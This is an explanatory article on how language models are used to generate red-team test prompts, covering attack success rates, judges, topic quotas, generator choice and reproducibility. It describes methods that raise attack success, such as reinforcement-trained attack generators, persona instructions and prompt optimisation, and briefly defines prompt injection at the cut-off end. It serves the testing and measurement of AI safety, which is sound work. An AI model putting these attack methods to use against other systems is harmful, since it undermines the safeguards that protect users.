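# Generating red-team test prompts with a language model: generator choice, sampling temperature and reproducibility

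## What is measured when a model writes the test prompts

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it fail, for instance by getting it to give dangerous advice, leak private data or invent facts. Testers used to write the prompts by hand, but many now use prompts written by a language model. They run these prompts on the model under test and report the percentage that led to a failure. That percentage depends on the prompts as well as the tested model, though readers tend to attribute it to the tested model alone. It therefore also depends on which model wrote the prompts, the instructions that model was given and the settings it ran under.

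### From a test goal to a verdict

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) laid out the usual set-up, which has three parts. The generator is the language model that writes the test prompts. The target is the model or system under test, which replies to the prompts. The judge, which may be a model, a simple classifier or a person, decides whether each reply counts as a failure.

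*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) gives a harmless example that tests faithfulness, meaning whether a model sticks to the text it is given. The generator receives a short passage about the Normans and an instruction to write a question that rests on a false premise. It might assume that the Normans came from southern France and ask how their Mediterranean origins shaped their architecture. The target receives the passage and the question, without any warning that the premise is false. It may correct the premise, or accept it and describe an influence that the passage never mentions. Three other models then compare the reply with the passage and label it faithful or unfaithful, and the reply counts as a failure if at least two label it unfaithful.

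Other goals follow the same pattern. Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, starts from a written description of a behaviour, such as flattery or a model's tendency to favour its own work. One model interprets the description, invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and then plays the user in a conversation with the target (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and in the main results a score of 7 or more counts as showing it.

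A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. The same instruction can therefore produce a different question on every run, and the sampling settings affect how widely those questions vary. The construction procedure is everything that turns the test goal into prompts, including the instruction and its examples, topic quotas, sampling settings and filters, and each run of it produces one prompt set.

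### Why testers use generators

The most obvious reason to have a model write test prompts is that it saves people from thinking up each one. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can generate red-team tests at a scale human teams cannot reach. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to devise, refine and generate tests for four behaviours.

Fixed collections of test prompts also become less useful over time. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom says this can happen because the prompts enter the training data of new models, or because models improve until the test no longer measures anything of interest. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) measured the second effect in *SSP-Bench*. On widely used safety tests, mean scores had reached 97.5% in one collection and at least 99% in another, which leaves little room to tell models apart. On new safety prompts generated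 by their own system, the gap between the best and worst models was 47.7 percentage points, compared with 14.1 on the fixed tests.

Part of that wider gap, however, comes from how the prompts were selected. Their system tests candidate prompts on a panel of models and favors the ones that are difficult and on which the models disagree. Llama 3.3-70B handled only 51.7% of the generated prompts safely, but its score on harmful requests in general could be quite different.

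### The attack success rate as an estimate

The percentage such a test produces is usually called the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals or prompts for which the judge records a failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66.

It is less often clear what the number estimates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use clinical trials to explain the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. A doctor wants to know about patients outside the trial, and for them these rates are only estimates of survival probabilities in some wider population. Comparing the estimates makes sense if both refer to the same kind of quantity, but not if one is for three-year survival and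 the other is for two-year survival.

An ASR, they argue, is likewise an estimate of an underlying "attack success probability". That probability has no definite value until the tester has fixed a success criterion (which replies count as failures), a distribution over the harmful requests that the test is about, and the conditions of the test, such as the configuration of the target, the resources of the attacker and the number of tries per request. In the simplest case, with one reply to each prompt,

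α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ],

where P is a prompt drawn at random from the distribution, L(P) is the target's reply, and s equals 1 if the reply meets the success criterion and 0 if it does not. Testers have direct access to neither s nor the whole distribution. A judge stands in for the criterion and a finite prompt set stands in for the distribution, and either can be a poor substitute.

The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to identical replies. On the same 520 replies from the model Llama 3, the measured failure rate was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another. The first judge rated Llama 3 as less vulnerable than its predecessor Llama 2, the second rated it as more vulnerable, and a human annotator saw little difference between the two models. Even a judge that is equally accurate on two targets can distort the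 comparison between them. If a target's true failure rate is α, and the judge catches a share h of the real failures and wrongly flags a share g of the acceptable replies, the expected ASR is hα + g(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two targets both truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the replies from each. With h and g at 76% and 16% for one target, and 90% and 30% for the other, the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

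Prompt sets can be just as unrepresentative of the distribution they are meant to sample. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another research team had written as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. For one prompt, complying would clearly have broken the rules. Seven were borderline and two were plainly innocent, so a high ASR on that set is weak evidence of whether a model respects the policy.

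### How the generator chooses the distribution

When a language model writes the test prompts, whoever chooses the model and its settings is in effect choosing the distribution of prompts. That distribution consists of all the prompts the construction procedure could produce, each with its own probability, and nobody writes it down. When people collect harmful requests in advance, they can at least inspect the list and argue about what it represents.

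In an invented example, a target fails on 5% of prompts about topic A, 20% about topic B and 60% about topic C. A tester gives two generators the same instruction to write 600 prompts on these topics. One generator spreads its prompts evenly, while the other writes 50% about A, 30% about B and 20% about C. The target's ASR is 28.3% on the first set and 20.5% on the second.

| Topic | Failure rate | Equal shares: prompts | Equal shares: failures | 50/30/20: prompts | 50/30/20: failures |
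|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 200 | 10 | 300 | 15 |
| B | 20% | 200 | 40 | 180 | 36 |
| C | 60% | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 |
| All | | 600 | 170 (28.3%) | 600 | 123 (20.5%) |

The ASR falls from 28.3% to 20.5%, although the target has not changed. A second target that does worse on every topic, failing on 8%, 25% and 65% of the prompts, would score 24.5% with the 50/30/20 split. Anyone who compared that figure with the first target's 28.3% would wrongly conclude that the second target is safer.

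Generators differ in the political slant of the questions they write. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions from the same description. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tested.

Fixing the topic shares would solve only part of the problem, because failure rates within each topic also depend on which generator writes the prompts. Alotaibi and colleagues controlled for subject matter by giving eight generators the same 500 passages and asking each for the same three types of question about every passage. The ASR of one target, Llama-3.1-8B, still ranged from 2.5% to 10.3% depending on the generator, and the confidence intervals of these two figures are far apart. This target looked weaker than the larger Llama-3.1-70B with six of the generators and stronger with the other two, but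 the two targets' intervals overlap in both of those cases, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. The models are also older, and the judge models agreed poorly with GPT-4o, the reference. Their majority vote reached an F1 score of only 0.325, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about which replies were failures. Some of the difference between generators may therefore come from how often the judges misclassified replies to each generator's questions.

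For the same reason, the 60% on topic C does not show that the target is weak on C. The generator may have written harder prompts there. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such results to scores from a novice's exam in one subject and a graduate's exam in another. They consider comparisons between topics sound when the prompts follow the requests that real users send to a deployed system, because the rates then describe behaviour in actual use. The shares of prompts that a generator happens to produce do not provide this basis for comparison.

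### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The makeup of the prompt set matters little to a tester who only wants to know whether a failure can happen, because one failing transcript is enough to show that it can. If the target fails on 60% of prompts about topic C, ten independent prompts on that topic will produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it doesn't estimate how often failures occur.

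Anthropic has separate tools for exploring a model's behaviour and measuring it. Petri steers a conversation according to the target's replies and can go back to try a different approach. Bloom generates many scenarios around one behaviour and counts how often it occurs. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to see how widespread it is.

Reporting the yield of a search as a rate is misleading. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that open-ended red teaming changes the test distribution as testers discover new attacks. In the example above, a tester who noticed that topic C produced many failures and moved every prompt there would see the ASR climb to 60%. This is a sensible way to search for failures, but it invalidates the ASR as a measurement. Similarly, Perez and colleagues note that a run without failures is evidence of low risk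 only on the distribution tested. If a generator never writes prompts on topic C, it will not reveal the target's worst failures there, however many prompts it writes.

### Three kinds of reproduction

For a measured rate, the natural check is to do the test again, and "again" can mean different things.

*Exact reproduction* means obtaining the same prompts, word for word. The dependable way to do this is to store the prompts as a frozen set and reuse it unchanged on every target. Running the generator again seldom works with commercial models. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers' interfaces either offer no control over the random seed (the number that starts the random generator) or do not keep outputs the same when the provider changes its infrastructure. A frozen set removes the generator's randomness from later comparisons, but like any fixed benchmark, it can become less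 useful over time. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if developers train the next version of a model on the stored prompts, the same test can no longer validly compare the two versions.

*Statistical reproduction* means running the construction procedure again and getting a result within the expected spread from the new set. Bloom's results are reproducible in this sense. The same configuration file produces different scenarios on each run, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite that file with each figure. Statistical reproduction can be checked only after someone has estimated the spread, which can be large. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 23 runs of one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well models use software tools rather than safety. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, even though the 95 tasks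 were the same in every run. The variation came from the tested model's behaviour and from a judge that rewrote its grading criteria each time. A generator writing new tasks would have been another source of variation.

*Reproduction of a ranking* means only that the target models come out in the same order. Deniz and colleagues ran their safety generation procedure three times from scratch and compared the resulting orders with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the agreement averaged 0.97, so, ties aside, about 97 of every 100 pairs of models kept their order. But the safety scores ranged from 52% to 99%, and an order is easy to reproduce when scores are that far apart. On invented facts, where all but the weakest model scored within about seven points of each other, agreement was 0.87. *How Sensitive Are Safety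 Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the judge's instructions change. Across 12 wordings, the safest and least safe of six models kept their places while those in the middle swapped.

Those three runs used the same construction procedure, and a ranking is less stable when the procedure changes. Anthropic's announcement describes Bloom's rankings as largely consistent across configurations, based on a test of self-preference in four Claude models. The technical report measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It gives 0.66 when the number of examples in the instructions varied, 0.63 when the length of the conversation varied, and only 0.38 when the reasoning effort of the models running the test varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the ranks of the other three shifted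 considerably as the reasoning effort changed.

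## Writing and fixing the construction procedure

Changing the construction procedure can change a failure rate and the ranking of the targets, so testers should settle the procedure before they compare results. Settling it means deciding how to define the behaviour, how to word the generator's instruction, which example prompts to include, how many prompts to request on each topic, what form the prompts should take, which outputs to reject as invalid, and when to stop.

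### One base model, failure rates from 4% to 42%

The study that introduced the method showed how much these decisions matter. Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model, for offensive replies. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language judged the replies. In the simplest procedure, they gave Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone:" and the number 1, and let it continue the list. They kept an output if it contained a question mark, cut everything after the first question mark, and sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. The prompt didn't ask for provocative questions, and the results were often small talk about work, family or hobbies, but 3.7% of all the questions (18,444) drew an offensive reply.

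This procedure is called zero-shot because the generator sees no example questions. Perez and colleagues then tried three ways to get more failures from the same base model.

Few-shot generation adds five of the zero-shot questions to the instruction as examples, favoring those that drew offensive replies. The chance of picking a question is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T is a number the tester sets (unrelated to the sampling temperature). At T = 0.1, the paper's setting, a question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.1. At T = 1, it would be about twice as likely.

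Supervised learning trains the generator further on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the resulting model to write new questions that draw replies the judge rates as offensive. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and Perez and colleagues tried three weights for this penalty.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Repetition (Self-BLEU) |
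|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People paid to provoke chatbots | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The target was the same throughout. Zero-shot and few-shot generation also used the same generator, and adding five examples to the instruction roughly doubled the rate. Training changes the generator itself, so the rows below differ in both procedure and model. In those rows, just lowering the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the rate.

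At the lowest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the generator learned to repeat that kind of question. The 42.3% is therefore largely a failure rate on one theme, whereas the 3.7% covers a broad range of small talk, and neither is the chatbot's overall rate of offensive replies.

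### Measuring how varied the prompts are

The last column of the table shows Self-BLEU, which can reveal this kind of collapse. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in one text also occur in another. Self-BLEU compares each prompt in a set with the others in this way, so a high value means a repetitive set. "If you were invisible, what would you do?" and "If you were invisible, where would you go?" share six of their eight words, so they score 75% if only single words count. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and took the highest match. Other measures gave similar results. For example, the share of three-word sequences that occurred only once fell from 70.5% in the zero-shot set to 23.3% in the most repetitive one.

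Self-BLEU values from different studies are rarely comparable, because they depend on the length of the word sequences and the number of prompts compared. The measure can also miss a large shift in content. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot experiment with a smaller version of Gopher, gradually lowering T so that the examples came increasingly from successful questions. Compared with that model's zero-shot set, the share of offensive questions rose from 4.8% to 36.1% and the share of offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4%, but Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7.

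### Defining the behaviour

Changing a few words in the definition can greatly change the measured rate. When Perez and colleagues had Gopher list questions that ask for someone's phone number, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one. When they changed "phone number" to "email address", 11,683 replies contained an email address. With "home address", they found only one address, which looked made up. The reported rate at which this chatbot "gives out contact details" could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 12%, depending on which details the definition covers.

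Behaviours such as flattery or self-preference need more explanation. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later implementation of Anthropic's Bloom, a good description covers what an observer would see in a transcript, any conditions or limits, and concrete ways the behaviour might appear. It also has to define what counts as the behaviour. In their test of self-preference, Gupta and colleagues showed the target several items, such as poems or code snippets, and counted any choice of its own item as bias, whatever reason it gave. Under that rule, a target that picked at random among three items would be counted as biased a third of the time. The resulting rate is useful for comparing targets, but it does not by itself show that a target favours its own work.

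Bloom turns such a description into a score in four stages: understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment. The understanding stage produces a fuller account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, so a misreading here can affect the whole test. The ideation stage produces scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, an example of how the behaviour might appear, and a system prompt for the target (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). During the rollout, the model that plays the user also makes up the results of any software tools the target calls. After the judge scores the transcripts, another model writes a report on the whole set.

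The configuration file records the tester's choices for all four stages, including the description, the examples, the model used at each stage and the length of the conversations. Each of these choices can change the result, so a Bloom figure means little without the file. Gupta and colleagues therefore want the two cited together.

One entry in the file controls diversity by setting the fraction of tests that start from a separately invented scenario. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten scenarios, each of which the generator then varies four times, so the set covers far fewer than 50 distinct situations. Meridian Labs replaced the fraction with named variations. A tester might request five scenarios with two variations on each, one that changes a trivial detail such as the user's name and one that adds emotional pressure, for 15 tests in all. The tester can then see which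 kind of change affects the target.

### Wording the instruction

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of the effect of an instruction's wording. It builds on an existing method in which a generator repeatedly rewrites a collection of harmful requests, and adds to the generator's instruction a description of a person whose point of view it should write from. GPT-4o served as generator, target and judge. Each version of the instruction was tested with the same starting requests and produced 2,000 prompts.

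| Persona in the instruction | ASR | Diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |

Adding one persona description changed the attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 17 points. The two-point gains from the mother and the yoga instructor are much weaker evidence of an effect. With 2,000 independent prompts, a gap of that size would be about two standard errors, but these prompts are repeated rewrites of the same requests and so are not independent. The yoga instructor's advantage also reverses when successes are counted by round. The generator worked in rounds of ten prompts, and 40% of rounds had at least one success with this persona, compared with 44% with no persona.

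The diversity figures likewise depend on the measure. The political strategist's prompts repeated more words than the prompts written without a persona. But Deng and colleagues also represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how much the successful prompts varied in the way they had changed from their starting requests. The two sets were almost equal on that measure, at 1.66 and 1.65.

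In an extended version of the study, which covers six targets from three model families, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) again found that personas can raise the ASR. The size of the increase depended on the type of persona and on the particular description, so it would be hard to correct for a difference in wording afterwards.

Some testers go further and search for the most effective wording of the generator's instruction. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) first ran each of 384 generated prompts 50 times to estimate how often it succeeded. They then showed a model pairs of similar prompts with very different success rates, had it propose ten additions to the generator's instruction, and kept the addition that gave the highest mean attack success rate (ASR). With this addition, the mean ASR rose and more of the generated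 prompts succeeded often.

The best of ten wordings in such a search probably scored highest partly by luck, so its ASR needs measuring again on new prompts. The search also fitted the wording to one target, GPT-4o, and Freenor and colleagues leave open whether it would work as well on others. If a tester tunes the instruction on one target and then compares that target with a second, the first may look weaker only because the prompts were tuned on it.

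### Adding example prompts and web search

Example prompts show the generator what a good test looks like and can change the character of a set without changing its topics. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 scenarios for a test of political bias, and repeated each version of the experiment three times. In one version, they added two politically charged example prompts, one from each side. The new questions were more charged in both directions, but the mix of topics stayed much the same. Bloom's standard instruction not to fixate on the examples may be part of the reason.

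That experiment classified the questions but did not measure how targets answered them. Gupta and colleagues did measure this for self-preference, and gave the generator between zero and four examples. One example raised the measured rate of self-preference, and more of the same kind added little. The examples presented several items and labelled one as the target's own. Without them, the generator tended to write subtler tests, such as ranking three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Both formats test self-preference, but a target may well behave differently when its own work is labelled.

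The effect of examples on the failure rate can also depend on the target model. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write three sets of 1,260 unsafe prompts, each with the same number of prompts per topic. For one set, the generator could look up examples of each topic. For another, it also saw examples of writing styles and persuasion techniques. The extra examples raised the number of failures from 216 to 271 on GPT-3.5 and from 267 to 368 on Mistral, but lowered it slightly on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Vicuna. The gap in failure rate between GPT-3.5 and Mistral grew from 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, although neither model had changed.

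For the third set, the generator could also search the web for recent news. Failures on Llama 2 rose from 21 to 54, but the total over all seven targets rose only from 1,121 to 1,126, so an average over targets would have hidden the change. Ugarte and colleagues suggest that Llama 2, released 16 months before the experiment, had not been trained on the recent events. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also generated each set only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

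The questions in Bloom's political test also changed a lot when Gupta and colleagues gave the generator web access and told it to look at the websites of the two main US parties for inspiration. The questions became overwhelmingly about policy and mostly neutral in tone. Because Gupta and colleagues made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show which one was responsible.

With live search, the same procedure also yields different prompts as the news changes. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) reused the set generated with web search in November 2024 and generated a larger one in January 2025, the month of Donald Trump's inauguration. Politics and controversial topics made up one fourteenth of the prompts in both sets, but accounted for 2 of the 15 confirmed failures in the November set and 29 of the 55 in the January set.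 The counts are small, but they suggest that figures based on live search should be reported with the date of the search.

### Setting topic quotas

Without instructions to vary its output, a generator produces some kinds of text far more often than others. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had GPT-3.5 write news articles on given subjects as training data for other models. With a simple instruction, 68% of the articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa. Their remedy, now known as attribute-guided generation, is to list the features that should vary, such as subtopic, length, style and location, and put a different combination of values into each instruction.

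Yu and colleagues drew the combinations at random, which balances them only on average. If six locations are equally likely, 600 prompts will contain about 100 for each location, with a standard deviation of about nine. A fixed quota of exactly 100 prompts per location removes this variation. Quotas have a clear meaning only if the categories do not overlap. Yu and colleagues found that a subtopic such as the effect of tariffs on manufacturers could belong under either "economy" or "international business", and they removed such cases.

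Red teamers soon adopted the idea. *AART* (2023) describes a method that combines safety policies, regions and uses of the product into instructions and labels each prompt with the combination used to generate it. ASTRAL generates three prompts for each of the 420 combinations of 14 safety topics, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques, for a total of 1,260 prompts.

In the invented example from the previous section, with failure rates of 5%, 20% and 60% on topics A, B and C, two generators measured ASRs of 28.3% and 20.5% because their topic shares differed. In general,

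ASR = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each w is a topic's share of the prompts and each r is the failure rate on that topic. A quota of 200 prompts per topic fixes the shares at one third. If the failure rates stay the same, both generators now measure 28.3%.

But the failure rates may differ too. Suppose topic C includes direct requests, on which the target fails 40% of the time, and role-play requests, on which it fails 80% of the time. Both generators meet the quota, but the second produces more direct requests.

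| Topic C | Failure rate | First generator: prompts | First generator: failures | Second generator: prompts | Second generator: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 40% | 100 | 40 | 150 | 60 |
| Role-play requests | 80% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| All | | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |

With 50 failures on topics A and B as before, the measured failure rate is 28.3% with the first generator and 25.0% with the second. The quotas have removed the shift between topics and cut the gap from 7.8 points to 3.3, and the remaining gap comes from within topic C.

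This happened in ASTRAL. Its quota for privacy violations was 90 prompts with or without web search, but failures on that topic rose markedly when the generator could search. Privacy became the topic with the most failures for both Llama models.

The tester could add a quota for role-play requests to close the remaining gap in the example, but every added feature multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer prompts for each. With three prompts per combination, a tester using ASTRAL can learn little about any single combination but can compare whole topics (90 prompts each) or styles (210 each). The generator still determines how each prompt is written, however many features the tester specifies.

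Equal quotas also don't reflect how often each topic comes up in use. If 80% of real requests concerned topic A, 15% topic B and 5% topic C, the same failure rates per topic would give an overall rate of 10% instead of 28.3%. When every prompt has a topic label, as in *AART*, testers can weight the results this way afterwards and report both figures. Equal quotas help because they guarantee enough prompts to estimate the rate on rare topics. Weighting works only if the prompts match their labels. A label records the topic the tester requested, so someone still has to check that the generator kept to it.

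### Choosing the form and the validity rule

Prompts can be single questions, conversations or tasks in which the target uses software tools, and the form can affect the measured rate of the behaviour under test. In Bloom's self-preference test, the rate tended to fall when the conversation went beyond one exchange, because the target could take back a biased first answer. The form also determines how much of the target's situation the generator controls. Bloom's generator writes both the target's system prompt and the user's messages, so it could push the target towards the behaviour. Meridian Labs shows how to guard against this by adding an instruction that the system prompt must not make the behaviour more or less likely.

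A validity rule determines which outputs enter the set. Perez and colleagues' rule was easy to apply, but it cut everything after the first question mark, so their results cover only short opening questions. They also required the questions to be different. A question that the generator writes a thousand times therefore counts once, and the ASR describes the list of distinct questions rather than the generator's typical output. The rule removes only exact duplicates, so hundreds of differently worded questions about invisibility can pass.

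Testers also need a rule for scoring prompts that never reach the target model. When Arrieta and colleagues ran ASTRAL's three original sets on a pre-release version of o3-mini, OpenAI's interface rejected about half of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. They counted these rejections as safe.

| Procedure | Prompts | Rejected by the interface | Confirmed failures | Share of all prompts | Share of prompts not rejected |
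|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic examples | 1,260 | 707 | 8 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| With style examples | 1,260 | 762 | 9 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| With web search | 1,260 | 565 | 15 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The number of failures as a share of all prompts describes the whole service, including its filter, while the share among prompts not rejected comes closer to describing the model alone. Both measures are legitimate, but the filter let more prompts through from the set with web search, so part of that set's higher failure count may have come from the filter rather than the model. A tester who chose between the two measures after seeing the results could make the differences between procedures look larger or smaller.

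### Deciding when to stop

The safest stopping rule is a number of valid prompts that the tester sets in advance, as Perez and colleagues did. Stopping in response to the results biases the rate. Suppose a target fails on 5% of prompts and the tester stops at the first failure, then reports one failure out of however many prompts it took. Sometimes the failure comes on the first prompt and the reported rate is 100%. Averaged over many such tests, the reported rate is

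p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. For p = 5% this comes to 15.8%, more than three times too high.

Stopping *within* a conversation is less harmful, because the number of conversations stays the same and the judge scores each one afterwards. Bloom ends a conversation when it reaches the maximum length or when the model playing the user decides that the behaviour has appeared. That model can still stop too soon or too late. Gupta and colleagues found that 45% of conversations with a 25-turn limit ended early.

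### Recording the finished procedure

Testers rarely get the whole procedure right on the first attempt. Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a small sample, checking whether it captures the intended behaviour, and adjusting the configuration before the full run. Any change after the full run begins creates a new procedure, and its results belong in a separate comparison.

The configuration file may not capture everything that shaped the prompts. A provider can update the generator behind the same model name, and a web search returns different pages a month later. Testers can also edit the scenarios by hand. Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as text files, with a record of the generating model and the date, and Meridian Labs encourages testers to delete unrealistic scenarios and write new ones. Running the configuration file again will not repeat those edits, so testers should either write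 down the rule behind each edit or keep the edited files.

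## Choosing the generator model

Changing the generator can change a failure rate by tens of percentage points. A different generator's prompts may differ in content or put more or less pressure on the target, and the generator may refuse to write some of them. Quotas correct much of the difference in content but very little of the difference in pressure, and refusals can leave a quota unfilled without anyone noticing.

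### What the generator asks about

In their experiment on political bias, Gupta and colleagues also compared four generators by having each write 100 questions from the same instruction. All four spread their questions fairly evenly over topics such as the economy and foreign affairs. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 strongly favoured questions that ask for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 strongly favoured questions about policy. Grok 4's questions leaned Democratic, GPT-5's were neutral, and Kimi K2 wrote noticeably more questions with a conservative slant. These models all date from the summer of 2025, and their successors may show different tendencies.

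A tester who checked only the topics would have found the four prompt sets similar. Gupta and colleagues did not run the questions on any target, so the experiment doesn't show how much a measured rate of bias would change. But a different mix of question types can change the rate, just as a different mix of topics can.

A quota for question type would even out the mix, but the tester has to know that question type matters. The tester can find out by having two or three generators write a small trial set from the same instruction. Wherever the sets differ, the instruction has left something unspecified, and the tester can decide whether to specify it. This check misses any gap that the generators have in common. For example, none of the versions that Gupta and colleagues tried produced many questions about cultural issues, so comparing the generators would not have revealed the shortage.

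### How hard the generator presses

Two generators can cover the same scenarios and still differ in how well they elicit the behaviour. To isolate this difference, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that conducted the conversations. For each of three traits, they compared a Claude model given hidden instructions to show the trait with the same model without those instructions, so they knew in advance which target was meant to show it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios per trait, four models played the user, and Opus 4.1 scored the transcripts from 1 to 10.

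One of the traits was a tendency to become more cheerful as the conversation goes on. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the unaltered one. When the other three models played the user, the gap was about 6 points. A tester who relied on GPT-5 would have badly underestimated the trait.

Opus 4.1 was the best overall at separating the altered models from the unaltered ones, but it also wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts, which may have improved its result. Gupta and colleagues have the impression that GPT-5 is better at simulating complex technical settings such as coding environments, so the best generator for one behaviour may be a poor choice for another.

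#### A formula for the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success rate (ASR) depends on the general ability of the generator and the target. They tested more than 600 pairs of these models, including 29 targets, on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They removed refusals from the generators so that a low score would reflect a lack of ability. Each generator had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the request counted as a success if any attempt worked. When they tried several attack methods on a pair, they used the highest ASR in the analysis.

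Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from law to physics. A generator's attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the targets, rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. ASR correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. They suspect that persuasiveness partly explains this, though a correlation cannot establish that.

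For any one target, the ASR follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the gap in ability changes. If x is the generator's MMLU-Pro score and y is the target's, the gap is

δ = logit(x) − logit(y), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the typical curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

The two numbers are medians over the targets, excluding four with poor fits. When the generator and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted attack success rate (ASR) is 31%.

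The formula has an awkward implication for a benchmark that keeps the same generator while the targets improve. For example, a generator might score 60% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 62% of the best one in the study.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 75% | −0.69 | 12% |
| 85% | −1.33 | 4% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

Over several generations of targets, the ASR would fall from 65% to 2% even if developers put no more effort into safety training than before. The newer targets do resist this generator better, but people who attack them will have better generators too. Against a generator that scores 90%, the last target in the table would have a predicted ASR of 31%. Targets also become harder to distinguish with this benchmark. The last two rows differ by only two points, so distinguishing them would require a very large prompt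 set.

Replacing the generator makes the test prompts challenging again, but new results are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones because testers can't tell how much of the next change comes from the new generator. They can link the two sets of results by running both generators on the same targets at least once.

The formula is a rough guide to the size of the effect. Panfilov and colleagues fitted each curve by varying the generator against a single target, so applying the typical curve to a series of new targets assumes that they resemble the old ones. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family gives this assumption some support, since it also predicted results for more capable closed models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models were far more robust than expected from their MMLU-Pro scores, probably because of their safety training. The percentages also do not carry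 over to frozen prompt sets, because the generators in these tests could revise their prompts as they went.

The models are old as well. The generators date from 2023 to January 2025, and the newest targets from the spring of 2025.

#### A test with models from 2026

More recently, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied prompt injection in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. The hidden instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so the test measured whether the agent would follow a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognised harm. Four Gemini models generated attacks against seven targets in 100 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the generator succeeded within 150 queries to the target.

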